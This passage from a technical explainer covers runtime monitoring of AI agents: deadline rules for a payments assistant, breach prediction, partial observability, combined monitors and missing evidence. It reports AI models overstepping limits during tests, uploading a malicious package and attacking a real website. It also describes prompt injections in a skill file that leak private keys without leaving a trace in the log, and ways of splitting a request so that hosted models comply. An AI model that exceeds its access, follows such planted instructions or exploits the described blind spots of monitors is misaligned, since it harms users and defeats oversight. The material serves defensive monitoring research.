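An operator who wants the notice sent on time still has several options. The strictest, from ContrAgent, is to require that a particular call be the agent's next action and reject anything else. After a failed transfer, the assistant could then do nothing except send the notice. This lets a gate stop the assistant from skipping the notice and moving on to another action, but it also prevents useful work, such as looking up why the transfer failed so that the notice can explain it. The assistant could also still stop without sending anything.

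A gentler option is for the monitor to warn the assistant, for example by adding a message to its input at 09:12 saying that a notice is due in three minutes. A language model processes its input only when software runs it, so if the assistant's turn has ended, the monitor has to start a new one to deliver the warning. The warning must also come early enough for the assistant to write and send the notice.

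The monitor could instead send a standard notice itself at 09:14. It would first have to check for exceptions, such as a fraud investigation, and check that the assistant was not about to send a notice too. The log should attribute the notice to the monitor, because otherwise an assistant that never sent one would appear to have a perfect record. If a standard text is good enough every time, the bank would do better to have its payment software send all the notices instead of the assistant.

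If all this fails, the monitor can only report the breach at 09:15.

Blocking an action can also cause an omission. A gate that enforced Kekatos and colleagues' rule on approval before sending information would hold the failure notice until somebody approved it, possibly past the deadline. ContrAgent searches its rules for logical conflicts, but it could miss this conflict because both rules can be satisfied if approval comes quickly enough. An operator should therefore test every act that an obligation requires before turning on a gate.

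### Predicting a breach

The timing of a fixed-time warning does not depend on how likely the assistant is to act without one. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates that likelihood from earlier behaviour. It sorts an agent's situations into states and learns how often each state leads to each of the others. The result is a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. Software can use the chain to calculate the probability that the run will reach a breach, and it intervenes when that probability passes a threshold.

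For Rule B, suppose the logs show that whenever a notice is outstanding, the assistant has a 30% chance of sending it in any given minute. (The figure is invented.) With k minutes left, the probability of a breach is 0.7 multiplied by itself k times:

| Time | Minutes left | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 09:10 | 5 | 16.8% |
| 09:11 | 4 | 24.0% |
| 09:12 | 3 | 34.3% |
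| 09:14 | 1 | 70.0% |

With a threshold of 30%, the monitor would intervene at 09:12. About 8% of failed transfers would reach that point without a notice, and in roughly two thirds of those cases the assistant would have met the deadline anyway. An unnecessary reminder does little harm, so this threshold seems reasonable for a warning, but it would be far too low for stopping the assistant altogether. The state must also include the minutes left, because the chain does not otherwise record when the transfer failed.

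*ProbGuard* tested the method on autonomous driving and on embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body, and reports that the method can improve safety while preserving task performance. A bank would have to learn the probabilities from its own assistant, and probably relearn them after each change of model, since a new model may be quicker or slower to send notices.

### The cost of finding out late

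Slow detection does harm even when the monitor finds every breach. A bank that learns of the transfer to Q within a minute has a better chance of recovering the money than one that learns of it a month later. Delay also lets a fault repeat. If a fault causes r breaches a day and nobody notices for D days, it causes r × D breaches in that time. At two breaches a day, a nightly audit limits the total to about two, while a monthly audit could let it reach 60. An operator comparing monitors should therefore look at the typical delay as well as the detection rate.

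Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how long the delay can be at a leading AI company. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that several of the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

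Anthropic dates the earliest incidents to April. When it began reviewing transcripts on 23 July, it found the problem and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By then, the earliest breaches had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

The models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models. With hindsight, a simple live rule might have been enough: if a test that should be offline gets a response from the internet, stop the test and call a person. An alarm on the first attack against the company's website might also have prevented the later ones.

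Anthropic has since added checks both before and after actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Automated monitors also searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. In evaluations run inside Anthropic's own sandbox tooling, they found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. They did find several configuration mistakes that models had already used, though this had not compromised any system outside the sandbox.

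## Drawing conclusions when some events can never be seen

An agent's record can leave out the events that a rule is about. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks a bibliography using a skill. An attacker has added one instruction to the skill, telling the agent to run a script to "refresh a cache". The script uploads the user's private keys to an outside server and then runs the check the user expected. The agent's own log shows only a single command that finished successfully.

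The log records that the agent ran a script, but never what happens inside the script. A harmless script would have left the same entry, so nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke a rule against sending out private keys, and later entries will not help.

### Runs that look alike

Two runs look alike to a monitor if they produce the same observations. Alechina and colleagues define this precisely using a list of yes-or-no questions that the monitor can ask about each state. Two states look alike if every question has the same answer in both, and two runs look alike if their states look alike at every step.

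Let [ρ] be the set of all possible runs that look like run ρ, including ρ itself. The three verdicts then become:

- **Breach** if every run in [ρ] breaches the rule.
- **No breach** if no run in [ρ] breaches it.
- **Unknown** if some do and others do not.

The real run is always in [ρ], so a definite verdict is always right.

A monitor is imperfect for a rule if at least one possible run gets the verdict "unknown". A monitor that reads the agent's log is perfect for "never run a script from a downloaded skill" but imperfect for the rule about private keys. On a computer that held no keys, it would be perfect for both rules, because no possible run would breach the rule about private keys.

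Ordinary runtime verification treats anything absent from an observation as false, so programmers can easily draw wrong conclusions about events the monitor cannot observe. Ferrando and Malvone (2024) drop that assumption in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*. Their example is a rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste and sometimes cannot distinguish a cut from a rust stain. They replace each fact with two explicit marks, "known to be true" and "known to be false". If a barrel has a cut but no rust, and the rover cannot tell which it is, the monitor records neither mark. They prove that whenever this monitor gives a definite verdict, a monitor with complete information would give the same one.

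They also separate a verdict that is unknown so far from one that will stay undefined. Suppose the bank's customers can also approve payees by telephone, and these calls never reach the payments assistant's record. At 09:10 the verdict on Rule B is "unknown" only until the 09:15 deadline. At 09:50 the verdict on Rule A is "unknown" because the user may have approved payee Q by telephone, and nothing the monitor records later will settle it. If the monitor reports both cases alike, the operator may wait for an answer that never comes. The case of payee Q should go to somebody who can check the telephone records.

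### Hidden breaches with visible consequences

A monitor that cannot see a breach may still see something that follows from it. Engineers call a system diagnosable if this always happens, so that the observer finds out about every hidden error. Bollig writes the condition as:

G(e → F K P e)

Here e is the hidden error, K means "the observer knows that", and P means "at some point so far". G and F mean "always" and "eventually", as before. The formula requires that whenever the error occurs, the observer eventually knows that it has occurred.

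Two of Bollig's small systems show the difference. In both, the observer can see p and r but not e, and each run is a sequence of steps:

| System | Runs without an error | Runs with an error | Diagnosable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | p, p, p, p, … | p, …, p with e, p, r, r, r, … | Yes |
| S₂ | p, p, p, p, … | p, …, p with e, p, p, p, … | No |

In S₁, r appears only after an error, so an observer who sees r knows that an error has occurred. In S₂, the observer sees an endless series of p whether or not an error has occurred, so no monitor that relies on these observations can detect the error.

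For the payments assistant, e might be a transfer made inside a script. If the bank compares its ledger with the assistant's record every night, each hidden transfer produces a mismatch, so the system resembles S₁. If the script can also alter the ledger, the system resembles S₂.

"Eventually" sets no time limit, so an operator will usually want a limit of D steps. The condition becomes G(e → Xᴰ K P e), where Xᴰ means "D steps later". S₁ meets it with D = 2. Bollig proves that a system fails this condition if and only if, for some step k, it has two runs that look alike up to step k + D, one with an error at step k and the other with no error up to step k + D. Given a finite model of the system, a program can search for such a pair in polynomial time. If there is none, an operator can build a detector that catches every error within D steps and never raises a false alarm.

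For a language-model agent, an engineer can model every sequence of calls that the agent's tools and permissions allow, then search the model for a breach and an innocent run that leave the same record. The model contains every run of the real agent and many more, so if it has no such pair, the real system has none either. If it does have one, the result is less clear, because the real agent may never behave that way. The search is useful even on paper, where an engineer can write down a breach and try to think of an innocent run that matches its record.

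### The best rule that a speed camera can check

Alechina and colleagues return to their road with a 60 mph limit between positions 1 and 3, where a car can do 60, 70 or 80 at position 2. The rule is the obligation (p₁, O(p₂ ∧ s₆₀), p₃), whose parts are the trigger, the required act and the deadline. The monitor can identify the car's position, but its camera can detect only whether the speed is in the set {60, 70}.

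| Actual speed | Camera's answer to "60 or 70?" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Yes | Unknown |
| 70 mph | Yes | Unknown |
| 80 mph | No | Breach |

This monitor can detect the car at 80 but can never confirm that a driver obeyed the limit. If a better camera is too expensive, the authorities can change the rule instead. Alechina and colleagues look for a substitute rule that the existing monitor can always judge as obeyed or broken. Anyone who obeyed the original rule must also obey the substitute, and the substitute should miss as few breaches of the original as possible.

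They build it from two checkable versions of each condition. A *type* is one complete set of answers to the monitor's questions.

- **φ⁻, the inner approximation,** covers the types in which every state satisfies φ. When it is true, φ certainly holds.
- **φ⁺, the outer approximation,** covers the types in which at least one state satisfies φ. When it is true, φ may hold.

To establish that an agent breached an obligation, the monitor's observations must show that the trigger occurred, which gives c⁻, that no observed event could have been the required act, which gives φ⁺, and that the deadline arrived, which gives d⁻. The substitute is therefore (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻).

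For a prohibition, the monitor must establish with certainty that the trigger and the forbidden act have occurred and that the deadline has not yet arrived. This gives (c⁻, P(φ⁻), d⁺).

In the road example, the camera distinguishes the positions clearly, so the trigger and deadline stay as they are. Position 2 has two types, "60 or 70" and "neither", which means 80. The rule requires 60 mph at position 2. Only the type "60 or 70" contains a state that meets this requirement, so φ⁺ is "60 or 70 at position 2". The substitute rule is therefore (p₁, O(p₂ ∧ (s₆₀ ∨ s₇₀)), p₃), which in effect raises the limit to 70. It never flags a compliant car, but it misses the car travelling at 70.

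The paper prints the other type as φ⁺, which contradicts its own definition. Code that followed the printed version would require every driver to do 80, so the monitor would flag the cars at 60 and 70 and clear the only car it can prove was speeding.

Alechina and colleagues prove that their substitute is optimal, meaning that any other rule of the same form that the monitor can check, and that never produces false accusations, misses at least as many breaches. They require this to hold in every system that fits the stated background facts, because a substitute tailored to one system may rely on a coincidence. Suppose a monitor cannot see transfers, but the assistant currently opens a payee's file only when it is about to pay them. A rule that treated opening the file as a transfer would work at first, but it would produce false accusations if an update led the assistant to open files for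 other reasons.

The substitute can also report a breach late if the monitor can't confirm that the deadline has passed until some time afterwards.

### A substitute that misses nothing

An operator may prefer to investigate some innocent cases rather than miss a breach. Reversing every choice gives (c⁺, O(φ⁻), d⁺). The monitor then applies the rule whenever the trigger may have occurred, counts the required act as done only when that is certain, and enforces the deadline as soon as it may have arrived. It catches every real breach because c⁺ is true if the trigger occurred, d⁺ is true if the deadline arrived, and φ⁻ was never true if the agent never performed the required act. The same reasoning gives (c⁺, P(φ⁺), d⁻) for prohibitions.

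For the camera, φ⁻ would have to be a type that guarantees 60 mph, and no such type exists. This makes φ⁻ always false, so no driver can comply and the monitor flags every car that travels from position 1 to position 3.

| Actual speed | Breaches the real limit? | Flagged by (c⁻, O(φ⁺), d⁻)? | Flagged by (c⁺, O(φ⁻), d⁺)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | No | No | Yes |
| 70 mph | Yes | No | Yes |
| 80 mph | Yes | Yes | Yes |

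The wide version is useless here, but it can work well when the monitor can detect at least one sure sign of compliance. Suppose the bank's monitor can detect whether the assistant emailed the account holder and whether it used the standard template for failed transfers, but has no access to the text. For Rule B, φ⁺ is "the assistant sends any email to the account holder" and φ⁻ is "the assistant sends the template". On the morning described earlier, no email went out before 09:15, so both versions report the breach. If the assistant had sent an email in its own words at 09:10, only the wide version would have reported one. The bank could run both versions, act automatically on alarms from the narrow one, and have a person read the email when only the wide one raises an alarm.

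Computing these approximations can be slow, because k questions give up to 2ᵏ types and the method has to examine each one. Alechina and colleagues show that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case, because the task is at least as hard as interpolation. An interpolation problem starts with a formula φ that implies another formula ψ, and the goal is to find a formula that follows from φ, implies ψ, and uses only the vocabulary they share. If the monitor's questions are that shared vocabulary, then φ⁺ is a solution, because it is the strongest formula in the vocabulary that follows from φ and so must also imply ψ. Under a standard assumption in cryptography, some interpolation problems have only exponentially long solutions.

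For a single operating rule, the amount of computation is rarely a problem. The monitor on the road has four questions and so 16 possible types, but only four of these can occur, and an engineer has to do the calculation only once.

### What a partial view can confirm

In some systems the monitor sees certain actions clearly and others not at all. Criado and Such (2015), in *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability*, set out what observation alone can establish in that case:

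| What the monitor saw | Obligation to do the act | Prohibition of the act |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Met | Breached |
| Every action, and none was the act | Breached | Obeyed |
| Only some actions, and none was the act | Unknown | Unknown |

A monitor that cannot observe every action can still confirm that an agent met an obligation or breached a prohibition, because it only needs to observe the required or forbidden act once. But it cannot confirm that the agent breached an obligation or obeyed a prohibition, because the act may have happened unobserved.

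This makes forbidden acts easier to catch than omissions, such as the missing notice under Rule B. A breach of Rule A is also hard to prove, even though the rule is a prohibition, because the transfer to Q was forbidden only if the user had not approved Q in the past 24 hours. Seeing the transfer proves a breach only if the monitor can also establish that there was no such approval. Criado and Such avoid false accusations of this kind by applying a rule only when the monitor is certain that the rule's condition holds.

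When a record is complete, the absence of an event from it is evidence that the event did not happen. Bühler and colleagues recorded three runs of an agent on the bibliography task, this time with an unaltered skill that told the agent to search Google Scholar and PubMed for each entry. All three runs passed the task's tests. However, the record listed every outside computer that the agent or its scripts contacted, and it showed that no run had reached either service. An auditor with only the agent's own log could not have ruled out that a script had done the searches.

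### Reconstructing what the unseen robots did

A monitor can sometimes infer events it did not observe. Criado and Such illustrate this with three robots that move between six offices, labelled a to f. A robot must not move into an office that another robot occupies at the start of the step. Every robot moves at every step. The monitor has every robot's starting location, but it has cameras only in the corridors between a and b, b and c, and b and f.

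| Robot | Start | First move | Seen? | Second move | Seen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a to b | Yes | b to c | Yes |
| 2 | d | d to a | No | a to e | No |
| 3 | e | e to a | No | a to b | Yes |

In the first step, robots 2 and 3 both moved into office a while robot 1 was there, so both breached the rule. The cameras missed both moves, and a monitor that relies only on sightings reports nothing for that step. (Robot 3's second move, into b while robot 1 was there, also breaches the rule as written, but a camera covers that corridor.)

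Robot 3 could have moved from e to a, d or f. The camera then recorded it leaving a, so the monitor can infer that it had moved to a. Robot 1 was in a at the start, so robot 3 breached the rule. Criado and Such call this an *identified* breach, because the monitor can determine which forbidden move the robot made.

From d, robot 2 could have moved only to a or e. The observations don't show which, but robot 1 occupied a and robot 3 occupied e, so either move was forbidden. This is a *discovered* breach, meaning that the monitor can establish that robot 2 broke the rule but not how. It also illustrates the general principle, since every run that fits the observations contains a breach. If robots were allowed to wait, robot 2 might have stayed in d, and the verdict would have to be "unknown".

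The same reasoning could apply to payments. Suppose a customer's balance falls by £500 with no transfer on record, and only the assistant can make payments from the account. If the account can pay only two payees and the user has approved neither, the assistant breached Rule A whichever one it paid.

Criado and Such offer two ways to automate this. *Full reconstruction* lists every combination of moves by all the unseen robots that fits the observations, then accepts the moves that appear in all of them. The number of combinations grows exponentially, so this is practical only for small groups. *Approximate reconstruction* considers each robot separately and ignores most constraints between them, which takes only polynomial time. Ignoring constraints leaves more moves possible, so the monitor draws fewer conclusions, but they are just as reliable. As the paper defines the two methods, only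 the approximate one looks for discovered breaches, so only it would catch robot 2.

They tested both methods in simulations in which robots moved at random through randomly generated buildings for 100 steps, with 100 repetitions. The table gives the share of all breaches detected in the larger buildings, which had up to 500 offices and 250 robots.

| Corridors with cameras | Observation alone | Approximate reconstruction, identified | Approximate reconstruction, discovered |
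|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14% | 9% |
| 40% | 31% | 40% | 12% |
| 60% | 55% | 71% | 10% |
| 80% | 78% | 91% | 4% |

On average, approximate reconstruction detected 39% more breaches than observation alone. This and the other average gains below are relative increases, not percentage points. When Criado and Such varied the number of corridors instead of the number of cameras, the average gain was 43%. In small buildings, with at most ten offices and five robots, full reconstruction did about as well as the approximate method.

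Further simulations used randomly generated agents, actions and rules, including obligations, and each was repeated 1,000 times. Approximate reconstruction gained 74% on average in simulations that varied how much the monitor could see, and 56% in those that varied the number of possible actions. Here full reconstruction did about 18% better than the approximate method, because different agents' actions depended more on one another.

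These gains would probably be much smaller for a language-model agent. Reconstruction works by elimination, so it needs agents with few options. The share of breaches identified rose from 51% to 98% when the larger buildings had only as many corridors as offices, which left a robot about one way out of each room. When corridors connected every pair of offices, the share rose only from 42% to 49%, with another 7% discovered. An agent that can write and run its own scripts has far more options than these robots. The robots also take exactly one action per step, so the number of missed actions is always known. An assistant may make anywhere from zero to fifty calls in a minute, so the number missed can't be worked out from the elapsed time.

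### Combining monitors

Two monitors that are each useless for a rule can be perfect for it when combined. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) represents a monitor by the set of runs that remain possible given its observations. Combining two monitors leaves only the runs that are possible under both.

The paper's smallest example has four runs, which can stand for four ways to handle a refund. The rule is that the customer must get the money on their card or as store credit, but not both.

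| What happened | Card monitor considers possible | Credit monitor considers possible | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card and credit (breach) | Card and credit; card only | Card and credit; credit only | Card and credit |
| Card only | Card and credit; card only | Card only; neither | Card only |
| Credit only | Credit only; neither | Card and credit; credit only | Credit only |
| Neither (breach) | Credit only; neither | Card only; neither | Neither |

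Each monitor alone always returns "unknown", because its two candidate runs include one breach and one proper refund. The two monitors' observations together always identify the run. An operator therefore has to combine the observations rather than the verdicts, since two "unknown" verdicts don't show whether a breach occurred. A single monitor that reported only whether both payments had occurred would also be insufficient, because it would report "no" both for a proper refund and for no refund at all.

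The method assumes that neither monitor rules out what actually happened. If one monitor records a payment that never took place, the combined result may be definite but wrong.

Bulling and colleagues also consider two cars that approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the two must not be on the narrow stretch together. One monitor detects the left car entering while the right car waits, another detects it entering while the right car is already there, and a third detects both entering at once. Each monitor misses some breaches, but the three together detect them all. Bulling and colleagues prove that checking whether a combination of monitors is sufficient for a rule is PSPACE-complete, and so is finding a sufficient combination among the monitors available. In the worst case, both problems are therefore as hard as model checking for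 linear temporal logic.

Observers who do not share what they see can draw fewer conclusions than observers who do. In one of Bollig's examples, a signal follows every error but reaches only one of two observers, and it could be either of them. One observer always learns of the error, so the pair can reliably report it. But neither can confirm that no error has occurred, because an observer who has received no signal cannot rule out that the other has.

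### Choosing where to look

Sensors and controls cost money, so an operator has to decide which ones are worth having. In *A Practical Resource-Constrained Norm Monitor*, Criado (2017) gives each one a price and a list of the actions or facts it reveals. To value a set of them, Criado multiplies the probability that each rule will apply by the share of its elements that the monitor could then observe, and adds up the results for all the rules. A rule's elements are the regulated action and the conditions under which the rule starts and stops applying.

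Because each purchase adds less value to a larger collection than it would to a smaller one, a simple method is reasonably safe. A program fills the budget by repeatedly choosing the item that adds the most value, then starts over, choosing the item that adds the most value per unit of cost, and keeps the better of the two collections. That collection is guaranteed to have at least ½(1 − 1/e), or about 32%, of the best possible value, and usually has much more.

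The measure of value is questionable because it gives credit for covering only part of a rule. A monitor that has a clock and detects failed transfers, but can't detect notices, covers two of the three elements of Rule B. It would score well but return "unknown" for every failed transfer. An operator should instead count the rules, or the likely breaches, for which a purchase would allow a definite verdict.

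A monitor that can watch only some agents at a time can choose them by what they are able to do next. *Selective Norm Monitoring* (Criado and Such, 2016) gives an example in which nobody may open a file that another user already has open. One user is not logged in and can only start a session. Another has a file open and can upload, download or close it. A third is logged in and could open that same file, so the monitor should watch that user.

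In simulations where the monitor could watch 40% of the agents, it detected 43% of the violations when it chose agents by this method and 26% when it chose them at random. Criado and Such also simulated doctors who had to follow real US laws on patient confidentiality. When the monitor watched 40% of the doctors, it detected 57% of the violations with this method and 40% with random choice. A bank with hundreds of assistants and a few human reviewers could assign the reviewers the same way, for example to the assistants that currently have access to an unapproved payee.

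For rules about what an agent's scripts do, the best remedy may be to observe events somewhere other than the agent's log. AgentSpy runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact another computer. In one run on the bibliography task, the agent's log contained a single piece of code, but the system record showed that this code had connected to a publications database 35 times. In the attack on the user's keys, the system record shows a program opening the key file and then connecting to the attacker's server.

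Bühler and colleagues tested whether fixed rules applied to these records could detect five categories of attack hidden in skills. The rules detected four of the five and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. Recording did not significantly slow the agent. System calls would still not show an approval given by telephone, because it never passes through the agent's computer. To check Rule A, the bank would have to connect the monitor to its call centre.

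## Noticing that evidence is missing

A monitor that can recognise every event a rule depends on may still not receive a record of each one. Records can arrive late, or never arrive because a machine crashes, the network fails or somebody blocks them. The table shows what would happen on the payments assistant's morning if one record went missing and the monitor treated the rest as complete.

| Missing record | Effect on the verdicts |
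|---|---|
| 09:00, approval of payee P | False breach of Rule A at 09:05 |
| 09:05, failed transfer | Rule B never comes into force, so the monitor misses its breach |
| 09:25, late notice | Correct breach of Rule B, but the notice appears to be still outstanding |
| 09:40, incident ticket | False breach of Rule C at 10:15 |
| 09:50, transfer to payee Q | The monitor misses the breach of Rule A |

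If the assistant had sent the notice on time, losing that record would have made it look as if the assistant had breached Rule B. A translation error that left out the notice would have had the same effect.

### Proving that something did not happen

A breach of Rule A depends on a missing approval, and a breach of Rule B depends on a missing notice. Only a complete record can prove that either is missing. For Rule A, the monitor needs every approval from the past 24 hours. For Rule B, it needs every record from the ten minutes after the failure that could be a notice.

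Other breaches need no such proof. If the bank allows two transfers a day and the monitor has records of three on the same day, no further record can undo the breach. *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence* calls this kind of condition *monotone-witness*, meaning that a finite set of events establishes it and adding events cannot overturn it.

The paper extends this to absences by having each source of events send regular commitments. For example, the mail system might report that it had issued 212 records by 09:15. If the monitor holds all 212 and none is a notice, the records and the commitment together prove that the mail system sent no notice by then. This works only if the mail system reports accurately and the monitor has a complete list of the other systems that could have sent a notice.

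### Why a monitor must sometimes answer "unknown"

The paper also proves a limit on what any monitor can do when evidence may go missing. It defines three desirable properties:

- A monitor is **sound** if it never gives a false all-clear and never reports a breach that did not happen.
- It is **decisive** if it never answers "unknown".
- It is **available** if it answers by every deadline.

The theorem applies to monotone-witness breaches whose evidence comes from at least two sources. If someone can suppress evidence, no monitor for such a breach can have all three properties.

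Suppose a bank has one assistant in its phone app and another on its website. Once a customer reports a lost card, the two together may transfer at most £1,000 a day for that customer. One day the phone assistant transfers £600 for such a customer, and by midnight the monitor has received nothing from the website assistant. Two runs fit this record:

1. The website assistant also transferred £600, but an attacker blocked the record. The assistants breached the rule.
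2. The website assistant made no transfer and had nothing to report. There was no breach.

The monitor has the same information in both runs, so it must give the same answer. If it has to answer at midnight and cannot answer "unknown", then "no breach" is wrong in the first run and "breach" is wrong in the second.

The general proof has the same form. It starts with a minimal set of events that establishes a breach, meaning that without any one of them there would be no breach. It then compares two runs. In the first, all of these events happen, but the adversary blocks the record of one of them. In the second, that event never happens, so there is no breach. The monitor receives the same records in both runs.

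The theorem assumes that messages can take any length of time to arrive and that an adversary can drop, delay or reorder them, or silence a source altogether. The proof works equally well if a broken network link causes the disruption. Sources are honest in this model, so the adversary can hide events but not invent or alter them.

There are three ways to escape the theorem:

- **Keep the evidence local.** If one source holds all the evidence, a monitor on the same machine doesn't have to wait for messages. A single agent that sends its log to a remote monitor does not escape, because the same two-run argument applies to its log.
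- **Guarantee a maximum delay.** If every record arrives within five seconds, six seconds of silence shows that the source sent nothing.
- **Drop the deadline.** The monitor can then wait for late records. Waiting does not help if the record never arrives, because the two runs then look alike for ever.

Without one of these escapes, a sound monitor that has to answer on time must be allowed to answer "unknown". A monitor that always answered "unknown" would be sound and available but useless, so the paper also requires the monitor to give the right verdict within a bounded delay when no evidence is missing.

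### Silent false all-clears

A *silent false all-clear* occurs when the monitor reports "no breach" and marks its evidence as intact, but the full record contains a breach. This is worse than an ordinary missed detection because the operator cannot tell the report apart from one for a clean run.

To prevent this, the monitor gives each verdict a second part that grades the evidence as intact, degraded, incomplete or unavailable. A verdict that draws on several sources takes the worst of their grades. If the grade is below intact, the monitor changes "no breach" to "unknown".

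The paper leaves "breach" unchanged, which is right for monotone-witness breaches. For Rules A and B, an operator should also downgrade "breach" to "unknown" when a record that would excuse the assistant may be missing. (Estimating how likely a missing record is to mean a real breach is a separate problem.)

### Sequence numbers and periodic reports

To apply the downgrade, the monitor has to detect that a record is missing. The simplest method is for each source to number its records in order. If the payments assistant's log numbers the morning's five events and record 2, the failed transfer, goes missing, the monitor receives record 1 and then record 3, which shows that record 2 exists. This test never raises a false alarm, but it cannot distinguish a lost record from a late one.

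Numbering alone has two weaknesses. A gap appears only when a later record arrives, which in this example happens at 09:25, twenty minutes after the failure. And if the last record, here the transfer to Q, goes missing, no later record will reveal the gap.

Periodic reports solve both problems. Each source sends the current time and the highest record number it has used, for example once a minute. If a monitor holds only records 1 to 4 and receives a report sent at 09:51 with the number 5, it can detect that a record is missing. If the reports themselves stop, the monitor marks the source as unavailable after a set time. The timer must run on the monitor's side, because whatever silences a source would also silence a timer running there.

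An operator needs both sequence numbers, to detect missing records, and "still running" messages, to detect when a source has gone silent. The twelve fields that Kekatos and colleagues proposed for agent records include a timestamp but no sequence number, so the operator should add one.

A source may also have stopped reporting too recently for the timeout to have expired. The monitor should therefore attach each verdict to the latest time that every source's reports cover, which the paper calls the *evidence frontier*. If the payment software's record is complete up to 09:58 and the mail system's up to 09:56, the monitor can report only on the period up to 09:56. For Rule B, it should wait for a report that covers 09:15 before declaring a breach. With reports every minute, this normally delays the verdict by about a minute.

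Records often pass through a relay on their way to the monitor, but the source should number them. If the relay numbers them and is destroyed before forwarding some, its replacement starts a new sequence and no gap appears. In simulations of this failure, silent false all-clears continued for up to 22 monitoring steps, the rest of the mission. Numbering at the source reduced the maximum to 7 steps, and attaching verdicts to the evidence frontier eliminated the false all-clears. Sources should also keep each record until the monitor confirms receipt. Otherwise the only copy may be lost with the relay, and the verdict can never be settled.

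Businesses that start and stop agents all day have a related problem, because an agent that has shut down looks the same as one that somebody has silenced. The researchers tested this with a rule that every sector of an area must be observed. When the monitor treated a silent source as gone, it gave 24 silent false all-clears. When it treated the source as still present, it left 27 verdicts at "unknown" even though the source's departure had settled them. Neither error occurred when sources recorded joining and leaving as numbered events.

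### One message per source per window

These safeguards need at least one message from each source in every reporting window. If a source sends nothing, the monitor cannot tell whether there were no relevant events or it missed some, so it cannot soundly report "no breach". One message per window is enough, however many events the source produces, because the highest number covers them all. The monitor then detects missing evidence within one window plus the timeout.

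The researchers estimated the data overhead on simulated missions with four events per source per window. They counted each event record as 96 bytes and each periodic report as 24.

| What each source sends | Bytes per window | Silent false all-clears | "Unknown" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event and a periodic report | 364 | 0 of 69 | 26 of 69 |
| Half the events and a periodic report | 192 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
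| A periodic report only | 24 | 0 of 69 | 69 of 69 |
| Every event but no periodic report | 340 | 25 of 72 | 0 of 72 |
| Nothing | 0 | 36 of 72 | 0 of 72 |

Dropping the periodic report cut traffic by less than 7% and caused 25 silent false all-clears. That number is high partly because the test used the two faults that only the report can reveal, a lost final event and a silenced source. Dropping event records instead caused no silent false all-clears, but the monitor could no longer detect anything.

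### A robot swarm with missing records

Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, tested these methods on a simulated surveillance mission. A language model plans the actions of each of four robots, three in the air and one on the ground. The swarm needs authorisation to collect a complete intelligence profile of a protected facility or to enter a sensitive zone, and its total radio emissions must stay within a budget.

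An attacker plants a note telling the robots to divide the work on the facility, so that one collects coordinates and the others collect imagery, communications data and access routes. Each robot stays within its own limits, but together the swarm breaches all three mission rules. In a separate study, weaker open models followed such notes. The strongest hosted models refused the request when it was stated openly, but complied when it was reworded or split into innocent-looking pieces.

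The main tests used a scripted version of the mission, run once without faults, once with the imagery record lost and once with a robot jammed. Each run contained three breaches, so there were nine to detect.

| Monitor | No fault | Imagery record lost | Robot jammed | Silent false all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor on each robot | 0 detected | 0 detected | 0 detected | 9 |
| Central monitor, best effort | 3 detected | 2 detected | 1 detected | 3 |
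| Central monitor with the protocol | 3 detected | 2 detected, 1 unknown | 1 detected, 2 unknown | 0 |

The protocol and the best-effort monitor both detected six of the nine breaches, but the protocol reported the other three as "unknown" instead of clearing them. Jamming affected two verdicts because it hid both the communications data and part of the swarm's emissions.

The researchers then removed one safeguard at a time. Without gap detection, the protocol gave one silent false all-clear when the imagery record was lost and none when the robot was jammed. Without the monitor's clock, it gave none for the lost record and two for the jammed robot.

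In 500 randomised missions with a lost record, the protocol never silently cleared a real breach, while the best-effort monitor always did. The tests show that the mechanism works as designed, but they don't measure how often it would help in practice. They also could not reveal a badly written rule, because the correct answers came from running essentially the same rule code on the complete record.

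The main tests also never removed an authorisation record, only an imagery record and a robot's reports. This gap matters for rules like Rule A. Two of the three mission rules allow the act if it is authorised, so losing the authorisation record could cause a false report of a breach. That possibility undercuts the researchers' argument that every reported breach is real because losing records can only remove evidence.

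Operators also have to choose how long to wait before treating silence as a fault. In 300 simulated missions with irregular delays, a 2-second timeout raised about 2.9 false warnings of silence per mission. A 5-second timeout reduced this to about 0.5 and detected jamming in about 4 seconds. A 10-second timeout raised no false warnings but took about 9 seconds to detect jamming.

### Records that arrive out of order

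MonPoly, the engine suggested earlier for the payments assistant, needs events in the order they happened. One solution is to hold records back and sort them. Basin, Gras and colleagues, in *Scalable Online Monitoring of Distributed Systems*, describe two common ways to decide how long to wait. A source can send a *watermark*, a marker that gives a lower bound on how far time has progressed. Or the operator can set a maximum delay and discard any record that arrives later. Discarding is risky for Rule B, because losing the late record of a notice that was sent on time creates a false breach.

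Sorting also delays verdicts that the monitor could already give. Klaedtke (2024), in *POLÍMON*, describes a tool that processes each record on arrival. In his example, an agent that issues a ticket must wait more than 100 milliseconds before issuing another. Record 4 arrives last:

| Record | Time of ticket | Agent | Verdicts given on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
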